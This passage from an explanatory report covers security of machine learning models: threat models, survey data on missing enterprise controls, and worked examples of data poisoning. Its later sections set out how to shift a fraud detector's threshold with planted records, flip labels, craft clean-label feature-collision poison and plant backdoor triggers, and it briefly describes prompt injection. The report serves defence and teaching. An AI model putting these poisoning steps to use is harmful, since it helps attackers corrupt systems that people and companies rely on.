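# Machine learning models built without security review: data poisoning, adversarial inputs and secure development

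## What security by design means for a machine learning model

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. A spam filter, for example, starts as a general-purpose algorithm with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it on many emails labelled "spam" or "legitimate", adjusting the weights until it sorts those emails well. Companies use similar classifiers to detect fraud, malware and phishing. They also increasingly build applications on large language models, which generate text and can search documents or operate other software.

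Security by design means treating resistance to attack as a requirement from the first design decision, alongside accuracy, speed and cost. In ordinary software, this mostly means securing the code. With a machine learning model, the training data also need protection, because anyone who supplies examples can influence how the model behaves. A team that plans for this early can choose which data to accept, how often to retrain, and what the surrounding software may do if the model gives a wrong answer. After release, it is mostly too late to choose the data, because they have already shaped the model's weights.

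### From collected data to retraining

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely applicable taxonomy of the attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition in March 2025. It divides a model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage. A company project has more steps, and outsiders can reach nearly all of them.

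Security by design begins with data collection. The team gathers records from customers, public websites or bought datasets, and anyone who can place a record in one of those sources can influence what the model learns. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and change their content. Labels often come from outside too. Developers of malware detectors take files from sharing platforms and label them with existing antivirus tools, so an attacker can choose the file but not the label.

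During training, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to fit the collected examples. To interfere at this stage, an outsider needs a way into the code or the components, such as a third-party library or a ready-made model that the team downloads and fine-tunes. Fine-tuning means continuing the training on the team's own data. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which behaviour planted in a ready-made model survived fine-tuning.

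The team then tests the model on examples it held back from training. Outsiders rarely interfere with this step directly, but developers usually draw the test and training sets from the same collection, so data that an attacker has tampered with can end up in both.

How a company releases a model determines how much an attacker can see. Publishing the weights lets an attacker study the whole model, while offering only a query interface limits them to sending inputs and reading answers. Once the model is in use, its inputs come from outside, and a language-model application may also read web pages or documents written by strangers. The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence hidden in a document can act as a command, an attack called prompt injection.

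Finally, many companies retrain a model on data it received in use, so deployment feeds back into training. All the documented poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list exploited this loop. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and let it learn from its conversations, but took it down less than 24 hours later, after hostile users had targeted it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift what Gmail's spam filter would accept. On VirusTotal, a service that pools suspicious files, somebody submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family so that classifiers would mislabel it. In each case the attackers began after the first release and relied on later updates to the model. Three incidents are a small sample, and poisoning before release may be harder to notice, but they show that choosing to retrain automatically on public input is a security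 decision, whatever other reasons a team has for it.

Four terms recur from here on:

- Data poisoning is adding or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wishes. The emails sent to retrain Gmail's filter are an example.
- An adversarial input is an input crafted to make a trained model produce a wrong or unintended output, such as a phishing page with a blurred image that a detector no longer recognises.
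- A proprietary model is one whose weights, training data or design its owner keeps private. A bank that fine-tunes a language model on its own contracts and keeps the result in-house has one, even if the model it started from is public.
- Formal oversight is a documented process in which someone outside the development team reviews a model and can refuse its release. If that bank's risk department must sign off the contract model, and may decline to, the bank has formal oversight of it.

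A proprietary model can still be supervised, because restricting who may look at it is separate from deciding who may stop it. The bank in the example keeps its weights secret but gives people outside the team a veto, while a start-up may publish weights that only their developers have reviewed.

### How a model fails without a bug

Every line of a model's code can be correct and the model can still fail under attack. The reason lies in what training optimises. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the usual goal as finding weights θ that make this quantity small:

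$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, and L is a penalty for the model's error on that input. The symbol in front means the average over inputs drawn from a source D. The formula assumes that the training examples came from D and that the inputs the model receives later will too. Poisoning violates the first assumption, and adversarial inputs violate the second because an attacker searches for an input that the model gets wrong rather than drawing one at random.

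To represent the searching attacker, Mądry and colleagues change one thing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make to an input, and the maximum selects the most damaging change for each input. The first formula measures average error, and the second measures worst-case error. A model can have a very low average error and still have a very high worst-case error.

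Their experiment with handwritten digits shows that a model can score well on ordinary test images and still fail almost completely under attack. A small neural network, trained in the usual way, read 99.2% of the test digits correctly. The researchers then let an attacker who knew the network shift each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, using a fast method that computes the change in a single step. Accuracy fell to 6.4%. The limit of 0.3 gave the attacker a lot of room, though it was below the 0.5 needed to turn every image a uniform grey and defeat any classifier. The network is also nearly a decade old and had no defence, so the figures don't show how well current defences work.

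Even extensive random testing can miss a rare failure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the system will usually look the same as one that never fails. That rarity offers no protection against an attacker who can compute where the failure lies.

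*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) extends the argument. An ordinary test set measures how often errors occur. Security depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and on whether different models share them, which would let an attacker prepare an input on one model and use it on another. The single-step method used on the digits finds errors that occupy zero volume in the space of possible inputs, but anyone who knows the method can find them directly.

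Poisoning can be just as hard to detect from a test score. If poisoned data reduce a model's overall accuracy, the team will probably notice. But a backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so the score looks normal unless the test set happens to contain that trigger.

Averages also mislead when a team tests several kinds of attack. Suppose one kind fools a model on 90% of inputs and two others never work. The average success rate is 30%, but an attacker who finds the first kind will use only that one and succeed 90% of the time. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience against adversarial examples, recommends worst-case measures for security-critical applications because attackers keep exploiting whatever works.

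Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), however, argue in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that training against the worst case can be overly conservative and can reduce performance on normal inputs. They propose models that withstand most changes to an input instead of all of them. That seems sensible where the changes are accidental, such as noise or poor lighting, but it is a much weaker defence against an attacker who searches for the changes that still cause errors. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* suggests that developers approximate the real conditions of use, since assuming that an attacker is always present is as unrealistic as assuming that one never is. A fraud filter that criminals probe every day needs a stricter standard than a stock forecasting model that no outsider supplies with data or sees.

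A requirement for low worst-case error is hard to check. Carlini and colleagues explain that computing the exact value is usually intractable, so evaluators run the best attacks they have, and an attack may fail only because it is weak. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a system is secure, but Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that most defences are adopted because they seem to work in practice. Language models may be even harder to secure. A NIST release describes a proof by Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt, though the proof does not show attackers how to find the prompts that succeed.

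Security by design therefore has to include deciding what happens when the model errs under attack, since it cannot rely on preventing every error. Vassilev and colleagues describe one option, which is to treat the model as an untrusted component and build the application around it so that an output controlled by an attacker can do only limited harm. For example, an assistant that drafts refunds for a clerk to approve is safer than one that pays them itself, even if both use the same model.

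### Stating who the attacker is

How much resistance a model needs depends on which attackers it must resist. A threat model is a written statement of who might attack, what they can know, reach and change, and what they want. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of security without a threat model is either untestable or trivially false. For example, "this filter is robust" is too vague to test, but a tester could try to disprove the claim that "an attacker who can submit a thousand files and see the verdicts cannot get known ransomware accepted."

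Vassilev and colleagues first classify attacks by the attacker's goal. Attacks on availability make a system useless to others, attacks on integrity make it produce what the attacker wants, and attacks on privacy extract training data or details of the model. For generative systems they add misuse, where the attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions. SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section* reports that this class was called "abuse" in the January 2024 edition, and that the 2025 edition expanded the material on supply chains and added a section on agents, systems in which a language model acts through software tools.

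Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and works through the same interface as ordinary users. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps of the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attacks are more practical, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to find out the worst case. Carlini and colleagues nonetheless tell developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

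The last part of the threat model is the attacker's access, which connects it to the steps of the pipeline. The table summarizes the attacker capabilities in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Attacks it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Insert or change examples, sometimes with their labels | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Model files | Change the weights, or supply a tampered ready-made model | Backdoors and other planted behaviour |
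| Source code | Alter the training code or a library it depends on | Backdoors and other poisoning |
| Inputs | Modify what the model receives in use | Evasion; setting off a backdoor |
| Queries | Submit inputs and read the answers | Black-box evasion, direct prompt injection, copying the model |
| Outside resources | Edit pages or documents that a language model will read | Indirect prompt injection |

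A company that builds a malware detector faces an attacker who wants a malicious file to pass as harmless. The attacker gains nothing when a harmless file is flagged, so the overall error rate is the wrong thing to measure. The attacker does not know the model's weights but can buy the product and test files against it. Assuming that the attacker can make only tiny changes is natural for images but makes little sense here, because a malicious program can change a great deal and still do its damage. If the company retrains on files from a public sharing platform, the attacker also has access to the training data. A team that wrote down only "users can submit files" would plan for evasion but miss poisoning.

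NIST's taxonomy provides the vocabulary for such a statement but leaves the decisions to the company. It is voluntary guidance and does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept.

### Omission, weakness and attack

Discussions of machine learning security often fail to distinguish between a missing control, an exploitable weakness and an attack. A team that keeps no record of where its training data came from and who has changed them (their provenance) is missing a control. If some of the data come from a site that anyone can edit, and edits there can change the model's answers, the team also has an exploitable weakness. An attack happens when somebody makes those edits in order to change the answers.

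None of the three guarantees the next. A team that trains only on readings from its own locked-up instruments may lack the same record and still give an outsider nothing to exploit. The digit-reading network had a severe weakness that a check for missing paperwork would not have found.

Omissions, weaknesses and attacks also require different evidence. A survey of company practice can count omissions, and an experiment can establish a weakness, but only an incident can show that someone outside a laboratory had the motive and the means to attack. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish weaknesses from attacks. Researchers got past Proofpoint's email protection by training a copy of its model and using what they learned against the real system, and others found a way around Cylance's malware detector. Both demonstrations revealed a weakness, but neither resulted in a real-world attack.

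Real attackers have often used cruder methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in order to claim unemployment benefits. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of others, or used deepfakes. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their aim) cannot be calculated from this figure alone. At least one later attempt did succeed, according to US federal prosecutors, who said a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

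In a study of a commercial phishing detector, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. The sample excludes pages that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have marked them as uncertain. Incident records in general have a similar gap, since a planted backdoor produces no incident until someone uses its trigger. A company that has seen no attack therefore cannot infer from that alone that its model is clean.

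## Where enterprise AI projects leave security out, and how often

A company can leave security out of a model without anyone deciding to. Suppose a retailer's data scientist builds a model that flags fraudulent refund claims. She trains it on a year of exported transactions and shows it to her manager as an experiment. It catches more fraud than the old rules did, so the refunds team starts using it, and within a month it is deciding real claims. The retailer reviews new software before release, but this model began as an analysis and nobody notices that it has become a product, so it never gets a security review.

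Nobody takes responsibility for the model's security. The security team protects the server and the staff accounts, and considers the model's decisions the data scientist's job. The data scientist thinks the security team covers everything the company runs. Both assume that the makers of the machine learning library, or the cloud service that hosts the model, have dealt with attacks. So nobody asks whether a fraudster could file claims that train the next version of the model to accept his later ones as genuine.

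Two years later the data scientist has left. The company keeps no inventory of its models, so her successor doesn't know what data this model was trained on or who is allowed to retrain it. The monitoring system only detects crashes and unusual logins, so it misses a fraudster who has found a way to get approved.

The retailer is invented, but practitioners describe similar gaps. Researchers have measured some of them much better than others. For example, none of the studies below counts prototypes that went into production without review. The closest measure is whether a company has an approval process for AI.

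### What practitioners have told researchers

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Microsoft researchers Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. In some organisations, one person did both jobs. All 28 knew the secure development lifecycle for ordinary software, which attaches a fixed set of security tasks to each stage of building, releasing, running and retiring a system. Most had not applied it to their models.

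The paper gives two figures for its main result. In the introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In the findings, the figure is 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. The introduction's 25 may be the 22 plus those three, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The share is nearly the same either way (89% or 88%), but 22 of 25 is the better figure to cite because it includes only organisations that gave a usable answer.

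In the interviews, all 28 organisations called the security of their AI systems important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it and only five had a working knowledge of attacks on models. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threat and thought attacks on models sounded futuristic.

Many security analysts expected the algorithms in popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to be secure against manipulation already. A respondent whose organisation rented machine learning as a cloud service likewise expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Sixteen of the organisations built their models with such libraries, ten used cloud services and two built from scratch, so a mistaken assumption about suppliers could affect nearly all of them. Kumar and colleagues also found that security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to an attack on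 a model, and that analysts could not see what happened inside machine learning environments.

When the researchers asked which attack would hurt most, poisoning came first with ten votes, and adversarial examples got two. Nobody chose an attack on the supply chain or on software dependencies. The counts are approximate, because the votes add up to 29 although each of the 28 organisations had only one. The votes reflect the organisations' worries, which the researchers suspect were influenced by the fame of Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

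In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) used an anonymous questionnaire to ask 139 practitioners whether their systems had been attacked. Respondents worked for organisations in at least 26 countries, 22% of them at firms with fewer than 50 employees and 32% at firms with more than 500. Some reported evasion or poisoning attacks, but ordinary security problems such as poor access control and stolen computing resources were more common and worried people more. The researchers found no link between exposure to attacks and an organisation's size, its industry or how long it had run models in production. They had planned the sample to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed small ones.

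The sample probably leaned towards people interested in the subject. The researchers recruited partly through an online community for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, and some people they approached declined because they felt they knew too little. But many respondents' organisations had little in production to attack: 17% were just starting to develop models and 23% were still moving them into production. Grosse and colleagues also found that respondents confused security failures, which an attacker causes, with safety failures, which happen without one. Respondents may therefore have reported some ordinary errors as attacks and mistaken real attacks for errors.

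Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people in 2023. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main obstacle Mink's team found was a lack of exposure to these attacks and the related tools. It also cites Boenisch and colleagues, who concluded that practitioners' awareness was low because teams prioritised functionality and gave security little attention. That would help explain how an unreviewed prototype reaches production, since a working prototype already does everything its users asked for.

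For their own survey, Kakkad and colleagues recruited 12 professionals through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni platform, so some answers may be several years older than the paper. They tested six possible links between a respondent's background and concern about attacks on models, and three were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If no links existed, six independent tests would still produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time. Correcting for the number of tests leaves only the link between a background in privacy and concern about attacks.

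Twelve respondents are too few to show how common a view is, though their answers can show that it exists and suggest what a larger survey should ask. For example, eight respondents had worked with neural networks, and four of them saw possible security problems in the type commonly used for images. Even if the researchers had drawn those eight at random, the true share of such professionals who see these problems could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

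The same calculation casts less doubt on the 2020 interviews. If 22 of 25 randomly chosen organisations lack tools, the true share is probably between 69% and 97%, which is high even at the lower end. The weakness is in how the researchers chose the organisations. They left out start-ups, most of the organisations operated in the United States or Europe, and 22 of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, where one would expect more care than average. The interviews also predate most applications built on large language models, so the current share could be much higher or lower than 88%.

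### IBM's studies of breached organisations

More recent figures come from IBM's yearly study of data breaches, which the research firm Ponemon Institute conducts. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million. According to IBM's press release (2026), the study covers 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), the most detailed account of the AI findings, adds that the researchers conducted 3,558 interviews across 16 countries and regions and 17 industries. ComplexDiscovery discloses that it used generative AI in its work, but its main AI figures match those IBM has published.

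The table compares those findings with IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025).

| What organisations reported | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A security incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| No proper AI access controls, among those with such an incident | 97% | 92% |
| An AI governance policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| A strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
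| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |
| Regular audits for unsanctioned AI | 34% | 29% |

Every organisation in these studies had suffered a breach of some kind, so the 21% (about 126 organisations) is a share of breached organisations, not of all companies. It also covers much more than manipulated models. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes the category as incidents that compromise AI systems, training data or infrastructure, so a thief who used a stolen password to reach a chatbot's stored conversations might count. Each edition draws a new sample, so the rise from 13% doesn't track the same companies. Some of the rise may reflect wider use of AI, which gives attackers more systems to reach.

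Access controls here mean limits on who can use a model and its data, with more than a password required to log in. Among organisations with an AI incident, 92% lacked proper access controls. Only 40% of all the breached organisations, including those without an AI incident, applied such controls to AI models and data. Together, these figures imply that roughly half of the organisations without an AI incident had controls, compared with 8% of those with one. The comparison assumes that the two questions measured the same thing, which is doubtful because a manager whose model has just suffered a breach may be quicker to call its controls improper.

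The approval figures for 2025 and 2026 may not be comparable. In 2025, the 45% applied only to organisations with an AI governance policy. Since 37% had one, about 17% of all breached organisations reported a strict approval process. ComplexDiscovery treats the 2026 figures as shares of all breached organisations. If that is right, the share rose from 17% to 38%, rather than falling from 45%. If IBM kept the 2025 base, the share fell from 17% to about 12%. Either way, most of the organisations reported no strict approval process. The 25% figure for adversarial testing is uncertain for the same reason, and could mean a quarter of all breached organisations or about 8% of them.

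An approval process is also a weaker requirement than formal oversight. An organisation where the head of data science must sign off every model has a strict approval process, even if nobody outside the development team can refuse a release. IBM's new question on cooperation is more relevant to the problem of ownership. Only 19% of organisations reported that their governance and security teams worked together on AI. As ComplexDiscovery points out, though, respondents picked from a list of practices, so the rest did not necessarily keep the teams apart.

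IBM's release lists two leading causes of AI incidents, at 27% each: compromised APIs (interfaces through which programs communicate), applications or plug-ins, and wrongly configured cloud services. Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, writes that these were the entry point in about one in five affected companies. That conflicts with IBM's figures, in which each cause alone exceeds a fifth and the combined share would be 54% if no organisation named both. IBM's figures should take precedence because IBM published the study. Joos may have confused the share for these entry points with the roughly one in five organisations that had an AI incident at all.

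Similarly, Baker Donelson reports that 68% of organisations with an AI incident lacked an AI governance policy, while ComplexDiscovery applies the 68% to all breached organisations. ComplexDiscovery is more likely to be right, because the equivalent figure in the 2025 edition, 63%, covered all organisations. Just over half of the 68% had no policy, and the rest were still writing one. The share with no policy at all had fallen from 41% to 35%, so the 68% may partly reflect unfinished policies rather than neglect.

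The sample is a bigger problem than these discrepancies. Ponemon's researchers chose organisations by judgement, so nobody can calculate a margin of error, and they believe the selection favours organisations with mature security programmes. They did not test whether organisations that declined to take part differed from the rest. The answers are people's own accounts of their employers' failures, and they seem to depend heavily on wording. The 2025 edition reports on one page that 63% of organisations lack AI governance policies, and on another that 87% lack policies or processes to mitigate AI risk. IBM sponsored, analysed and published the work, and it sells the identity, encryption and automation products that the findings support using. That doesn't make the numbers false, but it gives IBM a reason to emphasise missing controls that it can sell.

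### Shadow AI

Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use without their organisation's approval. A typical case is an analyst pasting customer records into a consumer chatbot. ComplexDiscovery reports that 43% of organisations in the 2026 study had a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier, and that these breaches cost $5.39 million on average.

The retailer's refund model lacked a security review, but it was not shadow AI, because a manager knew about it and a whole team used it with permission. The two problems can overlap, for instance when an employee secretly trains a model and connects it to company systems, but they usually need different remedies. To find consumer chatbots, a company has to examine network traffic or software subscriptions, whereas an in-house model may be listed in its project plans and still not be reviewed.

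IBM asks about the two kinds of incident separately. The 2025 edition reports 20% for shadow AI and 13% for sanctioned AI. It also finds that attackers obtained customers' personal data in 65% of shadow AI incidents, against 53% of breaches overall. That pattern fits staff sending data to places the company doesn't control, but indicates little about poisoned training data. The 43% and 21% in the 2026 study can't be added together, because one organisation can suffer both kinds of incident.

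The sharp rise in shadow AI incidents may partly reflect better detection or greater awareness of the term. Companies without an inventory or monitoring can only guess whether they have been affected. In 2025, 11% of organisations didn't know whether they had experienced a shadow AI incident, and IBM (2025) found that 8% didn't know whether attackers had breached their AI models or applications.

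### How often attackers go for the model itself

One side of this debate takes its slogan from the title of a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient shows how a small change to an input would alter the model's error, and most attacks in published research use gradients to find the most damaging change. The crude tricks people tried on ID.me and the commercial phishing detector support that claim.

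IBM similarly found that the leading causes of AI incidents in 2026 were weaknesses in the surrounding software and cloud settings. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes IBM's researchers on "basic enforcement gaps that don't even require attacker sophistication." An attacker who can log in as an administrator has little reason to search for an adversarial input.

Organisations do report attacks on models. Among those with an AI incident in 2025, 21% named evasion, 17% prompt injection and 15% data poisoning, and respondents could name more than one. Of all the breached organisations in IBM's study, just under 3% reported evasion, about 2% reported poisoning, and about 3% reported model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data by querying the model. Supply chain compromises, a category in which IBM includes applications, APIs and plug-ins, were the most common, at 30% of AI incidents.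 Nobody in the 2020 interviews picked the supply chain as the worst threat, but Kumar and colleagues had asked about potential damage, while IBM asked about events.

These percentages depend on what organisations can detect. A stolen password leaves a record in a login system, but a poisoned example looks like any other row of data, and a fraud model that approves a bad claim may look mistaken rather than attacked. In the 2025 study, only 30% of organisations with a breach involving an AI model reported robust validation of their training data. The studies therefore probably undercount poisoning relative to ordinary intrusions. They could also overcount it, because a company that can't investigate a model properly might blame an attacker for a bad batch of data. The studies don't describe any independent examination of the affected models, so it is unclear which error is larger.

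The slogan is also easy to stretch too far, because an attacker can make a model fail without computing anything. Someone who blurs a logo to get past a phishing detector, for example, has carried out an evasion attack. Grosse and colleagues cite 15 interviews in which Bieringer and colleagues found similarly crude attacks. If anything, such attacks make the problem more urgent for an ordinary company, since far more people can carry them out. A team should therefore test blurred logos and reused documents before attacks that require full knowledge of the model.

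Rare incidents can also be expensive. In the 2026 study, model inversion cost an average of $6.07 million and prompt injection $5.89 million, compared with $4.37 million for compromised applications, APIs and plug-ins. Ranking risks by frequency alone would put them in the wrong order, although there were so few incidents of each type that a handful of very costly breaches could explain the gap.

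There is less evidence on companies that build their own models. The 2025 study traced 26% of AI incidents to models trained in-house, and these incidents affected about 3% of all the breached organisations. It doesn't report how many in-house models those organisations ran, so readers can't tell whether such models are riskier than bought ones. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) suggests that how a company secures AI matters more than whether it builds or buys it, but bases this on the similar incident rates of open-source models and those from outside vendors. That comparison doesn't cover models that companies train on their own data, such as customer records.

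### Did the missing controls cause the incidents?

The IBM study covers only organisations that suffered a breach, so it cannot show how much more likely a breach is at a company without access controls. Neglected controls surely led to some of the breaches, but a third factor could also explain part of the pattern. Companies that adopt AI quickly may have more models for attackers to reach and less time to secure each one, in which case their incident rate would be high even if access controls made little difference.

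Threats can also lead organisations to add defences. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations had more defences in place if they had already faced threats or expected to become a target. A survey could therefore find that well-defended companies report more attacks, and readers might wrongly conclude that the defences did harm. Companies with better monitoring would also notice more attacks, which would distort the comparison in the same direction.

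IBM's cost estimates have similar limits. In the 2026 study, identity and access management was associated with breaches that cost $225,622 less than average. ComplexDiscovery notes that IBM examined each factor in isolation, and that companies with mature security programmes may both buy more tools and contain breaches faster for other reasons. The saving might come from the tools, the staff who run them, or other characteristics of companies that invest in both.

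To learn whether a release review or adversarial testing prevents attacks, researchers would need to follow the same companies for several years and compare those that introduced the control with similar ones that didn't. They would also have to record failed attempts, because data on breaches alone would leave out the attacks that the control stopped.

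## How poisoned data changes what a model learns

To understand how a few bad records change a model that also learned from thousands of good ones, it helps to work through what training does with the bad records and to look at experiments in which researchers planted them on purpose. Surveys can record that a company blames poisoned data for an incident, but they can't explain how the data changed the model.

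Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, describe poisoning as a problem with two levels. The attacker chooses some data, the company trains on them, and the attacker's gain depends on the model that results. In slightly simpler notation than theirs:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\;A\big(\theta^{*}(P)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad\theta^{*}(P)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup P}L(\theta,x,y)$$

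- D is the set of honest training records, each with an input x and a label y. P is the set of records the attacker adds, and D ∪ P is the two together.
- 𝒞 contains every P within the attacker's means, for example any set of at most 25 records.
- θ stands for the model's weights and L for the penalty on each error, as before. The right-hand side is ordinary training: the company looks for the weights with the smallest total penalty, and θ*(P) is the result.
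- A measures how well the trained model serves the attacker, for example by the share of fraudulent claims it approves.

The attacker's part of this problem is harder to compute than the company's, which is just training, because the attacker has to train a model on each poison set P to find out what it achieves. Cinà and colleagues report that early methods were too slow for large neural networks, so later attacks approximate the answer. An attacker who can't see the company's model usually prepares the poison on a surrogate model, a copy or approximation of the target, and hopes that the effect carries over.

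### A fraud detector with one threshold

Suppose the retailer's refund model gives each claim a score from 0 to 100 and flags every claim above a threshold. To train it, the company computes the mean scores of the legitimate and fraudulent claims, then sets the threshold midway between them. (A mean minimises the total squared distance to the scores, so this is a simple case of minimising a penalty.) With 100 legitimate claims averaging 20 and 100 fraudulent claims averaging 80, the threshold is 50.

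A fraudster now gets 25 records into the training data that score 100 and carry the label "legitimate". He doesn't need access to the database. He could make 25 honest claims that look as suspicious as possible, and wait for staff to investigate and approve them. The mean of the legitimate class and the threshold become:

$$\frac{100\times 20+25\times 100}{125}=36\qquad\qquad\frac{36+80}{2}=58$$

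A fraudulent claim that scores 55 now passes. Here D is the 200 original records, P is the 25 new ones, and A is the height of the threshold. If 𝒞 allows 25 records with scores of up to 100, the fraudster can't raise the threshold any higher than this. Fifteen records would have been enough to move it just past 55.

The company may not notice the damage in its accuracy figures. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the company tests on clean records, the model misses about 0.13% of frauds with the threshold at 50 and about 1.4%, ten times as many, with it at 58. But if half the test set is fraud, accuracy drops only from 99.9% to 99.3%, because few claims score between 50 and 58. If just one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, accuracy rises from 99.87% to 99.98% because the higher threshold flags fewer honest customers, so judged by accuracy alone,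 retraining would seem to have improved the model.

A test set drawn from the poisoned collection would reveal more in this case. The 25 planted records score 100, so the model classifies them as fraudulent even though they are labelled legitimate, and about one record in nine would count as an error. The fraudster can avoid this by instead adding 80 records that score 56. These also move the threshold to 58, so the retrained model classifies all 80 as legitimate, matching their labels. He needs more than three times as many records, but they no longer count as errors in the test.

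### Label flipping, clean-label poisoning and backdoors

In label flipping, the attacker leaves the inputs unchanged and changes some of their labels. Someone with access to the retailer's labels could mark existing frauds as legitimate and wait for the next training run.

| What the attacker does | Legitimate mean | Fraud mean | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Adds 25 records scoring 100 as legitimate | 36 | 80 | 58 |
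| Adds 80 records scoring 56 as legitimate | 36 | 80 | 58 |
| Relabels 20 frauds averaging 80 as legitimate | 30 | 80 | 55 |
| Relabels 20 frauds averaging 60 as legitimate | 26.7 | 85 | 55.8 |

Relabelling low-scoring frauds works slightly better than relabelling average ones, because removing them from the fraud class raises its mean. Reviewers are also least likely to question the new labels on these records. Choosing the best labels to flip is much harder with more complicated models. Cinà and colleagues note that random flips can be far from the best choice and that finding the best set is computationally intractable, so attackers rely on shortcuts.

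Checking labels carefully can stop label flipping, but it doesn't stop clean-label poisoning, in which every label is correct. The fraudster's 25 honest but suspicious-looking claims are a crude example. Researchers have developed a more precise version for neural networks that a company fine-tunes. These networks have a feature extractor, written φ, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a final layer that makes a decision from those numbers. An attacker who wants a document checker to accept one particular forged invoice, z, could proceed as follows:

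1. He takes a genuine invoice, x, and looks for a change δ, too small for a person to notice, that makes its features nearly match those of the forgery. In symbols, he minimises ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖², the squared distance between the two lists of numbers.
2. He submits the altered genuine invoice. A clerk looks at it and correctly labels it "genuine".
3. The company trains the final layer, which learns to treat inputs with those features as genuine.
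4. He submits the forgery, unchanged. Its features fall in the same region, so the checker accepts it.

The method depends on knowing the feature extractor φ. Cinà and colleagues report that it works less well when the attacker has to guess the extractor, and that it may fail when the company trains the whole network from scratch, because the features then change. Preparing the poison against several extractors at once helps the attacker to some extent. A company that downloads a well-known public model and retrains only its last layer makes the attack easier, because the extractor is easier to guess and the features stay fixed.

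A backdoor attack lets the attacker choose later which inputs the model will misclassify. He picks a trigger, adds it to some training examples and gives them the label he wants. For the refund model, the trigger could be an odd phrase in the notes field, added to claims that look fraudulent but are labeled "legitimate". The phrase predicts "legitimate" very reliably in the training data, so the model learns to give it a lot of weight. After release, the attacker adds the phrase to any claim he wants approved. A model that takes the notes as input could contain this backdoor, but the threshold detector in the example couldn't, because it takes only a score.

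A backdoor changes what A measures in the formula. The attacker wants errors on inputs that contain the trigger and normal accuracy on all others. In image experiments, the trigger can be a small patch, a faint pattern blended into the whole picture, or an everyday object such as sunglasses. Some backdoors are also clean-label attacks. Cinà and colleagues describe one whose trigger is an invisible wave pattern added to correctly labelled images.

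An attacker may instead want to make the whole model unreliable, but this has proved difficult against large neural networks. Clean-label versions of this attack assumed that the attacker could alter a large share of the training set, which Cinà and colleagues consider a very demanding condition. They leave open whether such attacks can seriously damage deep networks in practice.

### How poisoned records reach a training set

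An attacker's route into the data determines 𝒞, the set of changes the attacker can make. Someone who edits a web page controls its text or images but usually not its label. A labeling contractor controls the labels of the records in his queue. An employee with write access to the training tables can change both content and labels, and may also know which checks the company runs.

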